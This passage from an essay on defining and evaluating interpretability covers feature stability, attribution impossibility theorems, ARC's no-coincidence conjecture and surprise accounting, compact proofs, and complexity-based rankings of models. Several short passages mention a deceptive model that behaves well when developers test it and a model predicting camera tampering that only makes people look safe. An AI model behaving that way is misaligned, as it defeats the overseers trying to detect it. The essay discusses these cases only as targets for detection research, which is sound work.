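Randomisation tests check that an explanation changes when the model does, while stability tests check that it stays the same when nothing important has changed. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether the 20 most active features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. It measures the overlap between the lists from before and after the rewording as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of 20 share 15 features, they contain 25 different features, so the overlap is 15/25 = 0.6.

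These are the results for sparse autoencoders, averaged over each model's layers:

| Model | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.78 means the lists share 17 or 18 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means they share four or five.

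These figures come from a search for bad cases, and ordinary rewordings would probably do less damage. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the model's internal states for a set of rewordings, drew a box around those states, and searched the box for the state with the least overlap. Any actual sentence may not produce that state. The researchers also made the test harder by choosing words with many dictionary meanings. However, the search may have missed even worse states in the box.

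In the GPT-2 experiments, the model's own behaviour was unstable too, with 21% of the smallest rewordings changing the word it predicted next. A faithful explanation has to change when the model's computation does, so Ladner and Althoff expect stable explanations only when the model itself is robust. They also point out that an explanation listing the same features for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless.

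A fairer test would use only rewordings that barely affect the model's output and internal activity. It would also have to allow for the cut-off at 20, since a tiny change can swap the 20th and 21st features. But an auditor who uses features to block dangerous requests needs those features to stay the same when a request is reworded, so for her purpose stability is a fair requirement even if the changes come from the model itself.

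Stability can conflict with faithfulness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are closely correlated. Suppose applicants' salaries and tax payments rise and fall together. One loan model might rely on salary and another, equally accurate, on tax. A faithful ranking puts salary first for one model and tax first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one model or leave salary and tax unordered. Someone who wants to understand a particular model should therefore not expect its ranking to stay the same after retraining.

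### Attributions that can't answer the question

A method can pass randomisation tests and still be useless for a particular question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that give each input a score and have two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some reference cases.
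- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score is what it would be if that input were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference in output among the inputs.

Consider three models that score loan applicants on income alone. The applicant earns 50,000 euros and the reference case earns 20,000.

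| Model | Score at 20,000 | At 49,000 | At 50,000 | At 51,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 59 | 60 | 61 | +20 |
| B | 40 | 61 | 60 | 59 | +20 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | +20 |

Each model has only one input, so completeness fixes that input's attribution at 60 − 40 = 20. But a small raise would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C, and nobody could tell which from the +20.

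The theorem generalises the example. Someone sees the attribution for an input and must decide which of two descriptions, such as "rising" or "falling", fits the model's behaviour near that input. Any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution, because we can bend the function further away from the input until it gives that attribution. So there is a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. If she answers "rising" with probability p when she sees it, she is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. Her worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

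The proof holds only if some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes she is asking about, and the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent. It doesn't apply if she knows the model is linear, because the attributions then reveal its slope.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid the bad cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether someone could use attributions to tell if the output was sensitive to an input, or which way to change that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

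SHAP's +20 still correctly describes how this applicant's score differs from the reference score, but it can mislead anyone who reads it as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Scores close to zero don't show that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a raise would help the applicant, the bank can enter 51,000 in place of 50,000 and compare the two scores.

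## The conjecture that surprising behaviour always has an explanation

A bank can find out how its model treats an income of 51,000 euros by entering that figure. But trying inputs one at a time would probably never reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion applications. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations that could reveal such failures in large neural networks. People don't need to understand these explanations, which could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided that a computer program can use them to work out how the network behaves.

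This leaves out the human reader, the hardest part of interpretability to define. It also suggests a necessary condition for interpretability. If nobody can find even an unreadable explanation of a network, they presumably can't find a readable one either.

### ARC's chain of conditions

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, set out this reasoning in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* His example is a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. The model may be predicting that a real person will be in front of the lens, or that somebody will rig the camera to display a photo of one. A useful explanation has to distinguish the two. If researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a person was really there, they would have done the hard part of explaining the prediction. Christiano doesn't expect to find a single neuron like that, but he thinks the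 same reasoning applies to more complicated representations.

His argument connects three claims:

1. **Readable explanations.** Researchers can efficiently find explanations of a model's important behaviours that people understand.
2. **Formal explanations.** Researchers can efficiently find explanations in some formal language, readable or not, that are specific enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones.
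3. **Discrimination.** A computer can efficiently tell the model's good actions, which it predicts will keep people safe, from its bad ones, which it predicts will only make them look safe.

Readable explanations would give us formal ones only if we could translate them into the formal language. Christiano expects that we could, but concedes that this is hard to judge before anyone has defined the language. Formal explanations make discrimination possible if we can also check whether a given action happened for the reason in the explanation. In the other direction, Christiano has only a hunch that an argument for discrimination would probably suggest a similar argument for formal explanations.

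If discrimination is impossible, even someone with perfect labels for millions of good and bad actions couldn't efficiently train a detector to tell them apart.

Testing for primes is a small example of discrimination. If n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. A few composite numbers, such as 341 (11 × 31), also pass this test, but an intermediate step in calculating 2³⁴⁰ can distinguish them from primes. Dividing 2⁸⁵ by 341 leaves 32, and 32² = 1,024 leaves 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 341 can't be prime. Christiano wants to know whether a general procedure could automatically turn the weaker test into a better one.

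Christiano first considers the hope that explanations might be easy to find because they are no larger than the model. If 175 billion parameters are enough to specify GPT-3, perhaps 175 billion are enough to explain one of its behaviours, and a training process could search for both at once. He rejects this simple version because of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off. Its rules fit into about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in its behaviour may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. However, such a pattern affects the simulation only if it arises often enough by chance, so a search that needs no more computation than the simulation could also find it.

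Christiano therefore finds it plausible that explaining a model is never much harder than finding and running it, but he has no proof. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it very likely that good explanations exist and less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

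### Heuristic arguments and the digits of π

ARC needs a kind of explanation that is less strict than a proof, and mathematicians already use one informally. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but mathematicians widely believe it because the digits look random and nobody has found a reason for any digit to be more common.

In what ARC calls a heuristic argument, we assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then we revise our estimate. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can therefore turn out to be wrong.

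The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle behind such beliefs, which is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, a mathematician should be able to point out something that makes this unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof. ARC hopes the same is true of neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing explained it.

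### The conjecture, step by step

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) therefore proposes a precise version about circuits, which compute with bits. It has four ingredients:

- **The circuit.** C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It is reversible, which means that different inputs to a gate always give different outputs, so we can recover the circuit's input from its output.
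- **The unlikely property.** P(C) holds if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.
- **The advice string.** This is the explanation, and its length may grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it.
- **The verifier.** V is a program that reads the circuit and the advice and then accepts or rejects, in polynomial time.

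The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right advice for that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

To see how unlikely the property is, suppose that a random reversible circuit shuffles its inputs like a thoroughly shuffled deck of cards. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. Each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about:

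(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and we would expect 1,024 of them to produce ten final zeros. The chance that none does is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Real circuits have the property more often than this because some of them have a simple structure. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit always turns final zeros into ones, and a short piece of advice can state this. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with the property, however complicated, there is a short piece of advice that gives evidence that the circuit has it.

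The verifier V is allowed to make mistakes, and it probably has to. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. For these circuits only 2ⁿ inputs matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so about 1/e of the circuits, or 37%, have the property by luck. The advice can point out the untouched bits but nothing more, so V can't accept the lucky 37% without also accepting the other 63%. These mistakes are harmless because such circuits are very rare among random ones.

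### Failed versions and the link to NP = coNP

ARC first considered circuits that turn n bits into a single bit, and the property of always outputting 1. This version had two flaws. Many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice and try a few random inputs.

The next version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits, and the surprising property was that a circuit never outputs all zeros. Trying random inputs no longer works, because an all-zero output can be too rare to find by chance. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. ARC chose reversible circuits because random ones do seem to behave that way. ARC accepts that somebody may find a trick that makes the current version trivially true.

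The conjecture is related to, but weaker than, the claim that NP = coNP, which is an open question. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Does C have the property?" is in coNP, because a single input that violates the property proves the answer is no.

It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Take any circuit D that turns n bits into one. Build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1, it changes nothing, and if D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. An input that ends in n zeros keeps them only if D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when D never outputs 1. Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is a standard hard problem in coNP. (ARC's footnote reverses the last step, but its conclusion is right.)

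If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would be a certificate for "yes", and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal. The conjecture avoids this consequence by letting V wrongly accept a small share of circuits.

### What a refutation would show about neural networks

ARC says that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson go further in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), writing that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models.

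The word "common" seems too strong. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so an infinite but very rare family of contrived circuits could refute it. Training might never produce anything like them. A refutation would remove a general reason to expect explanations, but researchers could still explain the networks that companies build.

A proof of the conjecture would leave a gap too, because it would show only that good advice exists. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer discusses a reason why nobody might be able to find that advice. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it outputs. The original program and a record of the scrambling could still serve as a short explanation, but someone with only the finished code couldn't recover them.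 ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms.

Dunbar and Aaronson tried to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks by replacing the circuits with networks with random weights. In their version, the unlikely property is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. To judge how unlikely this is, they needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

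They found that this depends on the activation function, the simple function each neuron applies to its total input. In wide, deep networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve.

We can see why by following the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. If the activation function is z² − 1, which averages zero, each layer squares the correlation, so 0.5 falls to 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. If the function is z², which averages 1, a correlation of k becomes (1 + 2k²)/3, so 0.5 stays at 0.5.

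ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero, makes the outputs more and more alike. Subtracting its average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, fixes this. The result is an approximation for very wide, untrained networks. It provides a baseline for recognising a surprising network, but it doesn't show that surprising networks have explanations.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also needs a way to tell good heuristic arguments from bad ones. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

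total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

The surprise of the explanation counts the details that happened to fit for no apparent reason, and the remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. Suzuki and Wang's proof uses a similar sum, the length of an explanation plus the length of the corrections it needs.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Each row of the table adds an observation to the row above:

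| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each TRUE becomes less surprising once we notice that the last gate is an OR, since an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total by itself. Together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so the last gate computes "A or not A", which is always true.

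This score depends on our assumptions but not on a reader. Noticing the last gate adds one bit to the score because we assumed that AND and OR were equally likely. An explanation can also have the best score even if nobody would find it illuminating. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower score, ARC accepts the list as the explanation.

### Compact proofs

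We can score a proof similarly, by its length and by how much it guarantees. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, then worked out how the models did it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the weight a model gives it by about 3.4, and the model copies the number with the most weight.

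The researchers used this explanation to prove that the models reach a certain accuracy. They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which a computer carries out for each model. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's parts separately and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
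| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. The middle proof is about four million times shorter and guarantees an accuracy within five percentage points of the exact figure. It works because if a model of this type is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated ones.

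The shortest of the three proofs depends heavily on the explanation, because it uses the fact that some parts of the model barely vary with some of their inputs. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. When Gross and colleagues compared different models using proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

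Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this method in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) because it can test the accuracy and simplicity of a causal explanation from any source. An explanation that only sounds plausible does not help in constructing a proof.

A proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in either direction. A proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

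ARC concludes that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Its heuristic explanation of the same model comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do, but it estimates the errors instead of bounding them, so the estimate could be wrong.

### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods mainly by whether they predict a network's average output at least as well as sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how an explanation could do better. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three separate chances takes only about three million.

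ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this hope. For any network design, there should be an estimator, and for any setting of the network's parameters, there should be an explanation of roughly the same length as the parameters. Given the explanation, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

- It takes no longer than sampling, apart from a constant factor.
- Its squared error is no larger than we would expect from sampling.
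- It is "mechanistic".

Someone could cheat by giving the average output as the explanation. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer questions about the network that are chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. If there are enough possible questions, a list of all the answers would be too long to use as the explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer describes it as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no values, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. You try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator updates only for the inputs you tried and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, so it returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. Not extrapolating guards against a deceptive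 model, which might behave well on everything its developers try, though the result looks perverse here. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation, which would correct the estimate.

A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, presents the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability. The definition doesn't mention people, but it is incomplete until "mechanistic" is defined, because it leaves the difficulty in that word.

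ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network. They describe the activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and some further statistics, which they calculate from the layer before. In the simplest case, a ReLU neuron whose input follows a standard bell curve has an average output of 1/√(2π), which we can calculate without running the network.

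They proved that the method beats sampling by a factor equal to the network's width for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, if we want a sufficiently accurate estimate. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. When they had eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

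The method also did well on rare events. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

These networks have no learned structure, so the explanation can be empty. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations exist for trained networks, which is what the no-coincidence principle is about. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as a key challenge, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. In an earlier test on language models with one to four layers, Hilton and his team found that methods that use the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that don't use them.

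### Facts with no explanation inside the network

A language model continues "Marie" with "Curie" because people have written a lot about a physicist of that name. Nothing in the network explains why she was called that. A former ARC researcher thinks ARC's plan is most likely to fail on such facts. If a method can treat "Curie follows Marie" as a brute fact, researchers need a reason not to let it treat "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way, since that could leave deception undetected.

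The same researcher worries that searching for explanations could waste effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. Gravity would be a better explanation of both facts, but rediscovering it wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

Winer answers the worry about brute facts by treating the world and the network differently. We can use sampling to learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because no process has adjusted nature's parameters to mislead us. Training might have adjusted the network's parameters in a way that misleads us, so we have to analyse the network mechanistically. The distinction is sensible but harder to draw when the data come from people or other AI systems with their own reasons to mislead. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem so far.

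### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is about human understanding. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of systems like neural networks, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

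The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts". A concept is alien if the network's behaviour depends on it and no explanation could make it comprehensible to people. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, because people may be able to learn it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a necessary precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, and they explicitly offer no argument that it is true. If success means that people understand most of what a network does, the weak version is hard to deny as a precondition because it almost restates the goal. The weak version isn't necessary for more modest successes, such as finding the cause of one dangerous behaviour in a network that remains mostly mysterious. It is also hard to refute, because nobody has said how to measure "most" or how to show that no one can understand a concept.

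ARC's conditions don't depend on the principle. ARC doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. If a network were full of concepts alien to people, a program might still be able to use a trillion-parameter explanation to estimate how often the network would cause a disaster, even though no person could follow the reasoning.

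## Working with the concept left undefined

Researchers can make progress without defining interpretability or showing that something it requires is missing. They can rank kinds of models by interpretability, ask what is lost by insisting on interpretable ones, or drop the word and work directly on the goals behind it.

### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

People often say that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, looked for a mathematical counterpart to such claims. They count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, and they considered four questions:

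- **Minimum change.** Can we reverse the decision by changing at most k inputs?
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Do some k or fewer inputs settle the decision, whatever the values of the others?
- **Checking a sufficient reason.** Does this particular set of inputs settle the decision?
- **Counting completions.** If we fix some of the inputs, how many combinations of the others lead to a yes?

The answers resemble explanations people ask for. In Barceló and colleagues' example, a journal uses software to reject papers. It could tell an author which changes would have been enough for acceptance, or that any paper of that length in such a small font is rejected regardless of its content. It could also say that only one in 20 papers that don't cite the journal is accepted.

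They asked these questions about three kinds of model. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold, so it is a linear model. A multilayer network has layers of neurons between the inputs and the output. A decision diagram is a flowchart in which no path repeats a question, and a decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never merge.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
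|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means a computer can answer the question in polynomial time. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are the hardest in NP and coNP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are.

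Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first kind. Decision diagrams are more c-interpretable than multilayer networks for all four questions, and perceptrons are more c-interpretable than multilayer networks for all but counting. This agrees with the usual view that decision diagrams and perceptrons are easier to interpret.

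### Two questions about a loan

Suppose a bank computes this score and approves a loan if the score is at least 0. Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

score = 5 × job + 3 × savings + 2 × guarantor − 4 × debts − 4

An applicant has a guarantor and debts, but no job and no savings. Her score is 2 − 4 − 4 = −6, so the bank rejects her.

She needs 6 more points. A job would raise her score by 5, clearing her debts by 4, and savings by 3. To find the smallest number of changes she needs, we make the most helpful ones first. A job brings her score to −1, and clearing her debts as well brings it to 3. The minimum is two changes, because no single change is worth 6 points.

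The same order gives us the smallest sufficient reason. If we hold only her lack of a job fixed and set every other input to its best value, she scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and gets the loan. If we hold her debts fixed too, her best possible score is −3. So her lack of a job and her debts are together enough to explain the rejection, and no single input is enough.

This works because each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs, so a computer only has to sort the inputs, even if there are thousands. In a multilayer network, having a job might help only applicants without debts, so the best single change may not be part of the best pair of changes. Barceló and colleagues show that such networks can simulate any logical circuit, so questions about them can be as hard to answer as questions about logic.

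Sorting doesn't help us count how many combinations of inputs get a "yes". There are eight kinds of applicant without a job, and the bank approves only one of them, the kind with savings, a guarantor and no debts. With 60 free inputs, there would be more than 10¹⁸ combinations. In a tree, we can count the combinations that reach each "yes" leaf and add them up, but nobody knows an efficient way to get the exact count for every perceptron.

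The problem is easier than it looks from the table. If the weights are small whole numbers, as they are here, a computer can quickly count how many combinations give each total. For other weights, it can efficiently approximate the count as closely as we like. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for multilayer networks.

### Why there is no single order

Perceptrons do better than decision diagrams at finding the smallest sufficient reason and worse at counting, and they tie on the other two questions. So neither of the two kinds of model that Räz compared is better overall, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on which questions someone picks.

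It also depends on whether we ask about one decision or all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked for the smallest set of inputs that settles every decision the model could make:

| Smallest sufficient set | For one decision | For every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
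| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For diagrams and multilayer networks, the global question is easier. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons (sets of inputs that determine it, with none that can be dropped), and finding the smallest may require searching through them. But only one minimal set determines every decision, and it consists of the inputs that can change at least one decision.

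For perceptrons, the global question is harder. Suppose a model says yes if 6a + 4b + 2c + d is at least 6. The first three terms always add up to an even number, so they never total 5, and d can never change the answer. If we lower the threshold to 5, d matters when b is the only other yes, because it raises the total from 4 to 5. With hundreds of large weights, finding out whether some combination adds up to exactly the right total is famously hard.

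On this global question, perceptrons and multilayer networks are in the same class, so it does not separate them as the popular ranking does. That seems a poor reason to call them equally interpretable. The measure reflects how hard it is for a computer to find an exact answer, and people often understand a model well enough without that answer. For example, anyone who reads the formula can see that d matters little, whether or not it ever changes a decision.

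The ranking is also a worst-case result about how the work grows with a model's size, so it can't be used to judge any particular model. For a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a laptop could answer all four questions by trying all of the roughly one million input combinations. A perceptron with a million inputs belongs to the "more interpretable" class, although nobody could read it. A sufficient reason also has to hold for combinations of inputs that no real applicant could have, so *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies how hard such questions are when only realistic inputs count. Barceló and colleagues wanted to know whether a formal notion of interpretability would match the folk wisdom, and on three of the four questions it does. They don't claim to have found the right notion.

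They also tried to compare shallow networks with deep ones. The classes in the table don't distinguish them, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer theory, which treats the number of changes k as small, ranks networks with 6 layers as more interpretable than those with 36 on the minimum-change question, if the weights don't have too many digits. It doesn't distinguish 6 layers from 20.

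### What the rankings assume

The entries in both tables are theorems that need no unproved assumption. But concluding that an NP-complete question is harder than a polynomial one requires P ≠ NP, which was still open in December 2026. If P = NP, every entry would become polynomial except the two for counting on perceptrons and multilayer networks, which might stay hard. Some comparisons need stronger assumptions. For example, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for diagrams than for multilayer networks only if NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ, and the result about depth assumes that a series of further classes are all different.

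Neither Barceló and colleagues nor Bassan and colleagues list the Exponential Time Hypothesis among their assumptions. It held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with AI in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, and which also counts the solutions. The refutation doesn't settle whether P = NP, because such a running time can still grow faster than every polynomial, as 2 to the power √n does.

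OpenAI's algorithm won't help a bank answer questions about its model either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Interpretability as an unnamed restriction

Some people claim that interpretable models are less accurate, and others, including Rudin, deny it. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study this disagreement without defining "interpretable".

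They start with a set H of classifiers that a training algorithm may choose from. Somebody judges each one interpretable or not, and those that pass form a smaller set, H_I. The judgment can depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. Training then picks whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, from H or from H_I. The error rate of that classifier on new cases has two parts:

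error = lowest error of any classifier in the set + extra error from choosing with limited data

The first part is the approximation error, and it can't fall when we shrink the set, because the best classifier may have been one of those we removed. The second is the estimation error, and it often does fall, because a smaller set offers fewer chances to fit noise. Here is how this might work for a bank, with invented numbers:

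| | Lowest error | Extra error with 200 past loans | Total | Extra error with 100,000 past loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers | 4% | 7% | 11% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Interpretable ones only | 6% | 2% | 8% | 0.1% | 6.1% |

Requiring an interpretable model improves the bank's predictions when it has data on 200 past loans, but worsens them when it has data on 100,000. Researchers who report that interpretable models make less accurate predictions and researchers who report that they don't can therefore both be right.

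The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the set is. Dziugaite and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. The rules "approve anyone who earns more than t" have a VC dimension of 1. For any one applicant, some value of t approves them and another rejects them, but with two applicants, no value approves the poorer and rejects the richer. Their limit on the extra error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve it.

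Requiring interpretability can also make training slower, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the bank wants a rule with three alternatives, such as "(job and savings) or (guarantor and no debts) or (homeowner and over 30)". No efficient algorithm can always learn a rule in this form, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. But any such rule can be rewritten as a list of conditions that must all hold, one of which here would be "job or guarantor or homeowner". This rule becomes eight conditions, and longer rules can become thousands. An efficient algorithm can learn such a list, which predicts just as well but is much harder to read.

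Because Dziugaite and colleagues never say what is in H_I, most of their conclusions would hold for a restriction to any set of classifiers, even one chosen at random. They accept this, and reply that whatever follows from restricting a learner also follows from requiring interpretability, as long as the requirement acts as a restriction. They are right, and so people who disagree about the definition can use the same theory. But the theory shows only that the requirement may have a drawback for the bank. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), which adopts the same approach, points out that we can measure this drawback by the accuracy lost. To do so, the bank has to decide which models count as interpretable, which again raises the disputed question of how to define the term.

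The set-up also leaves out much of what people argue about. Each classifier either passes or fails, everyone has to agree on the verdict, and nobody can call one prediction clearer than another. The ban on using the training data would exclude a hospital that approves models whose explanations look sensible on the scans it trained them on.

### Pursuing the goals directly

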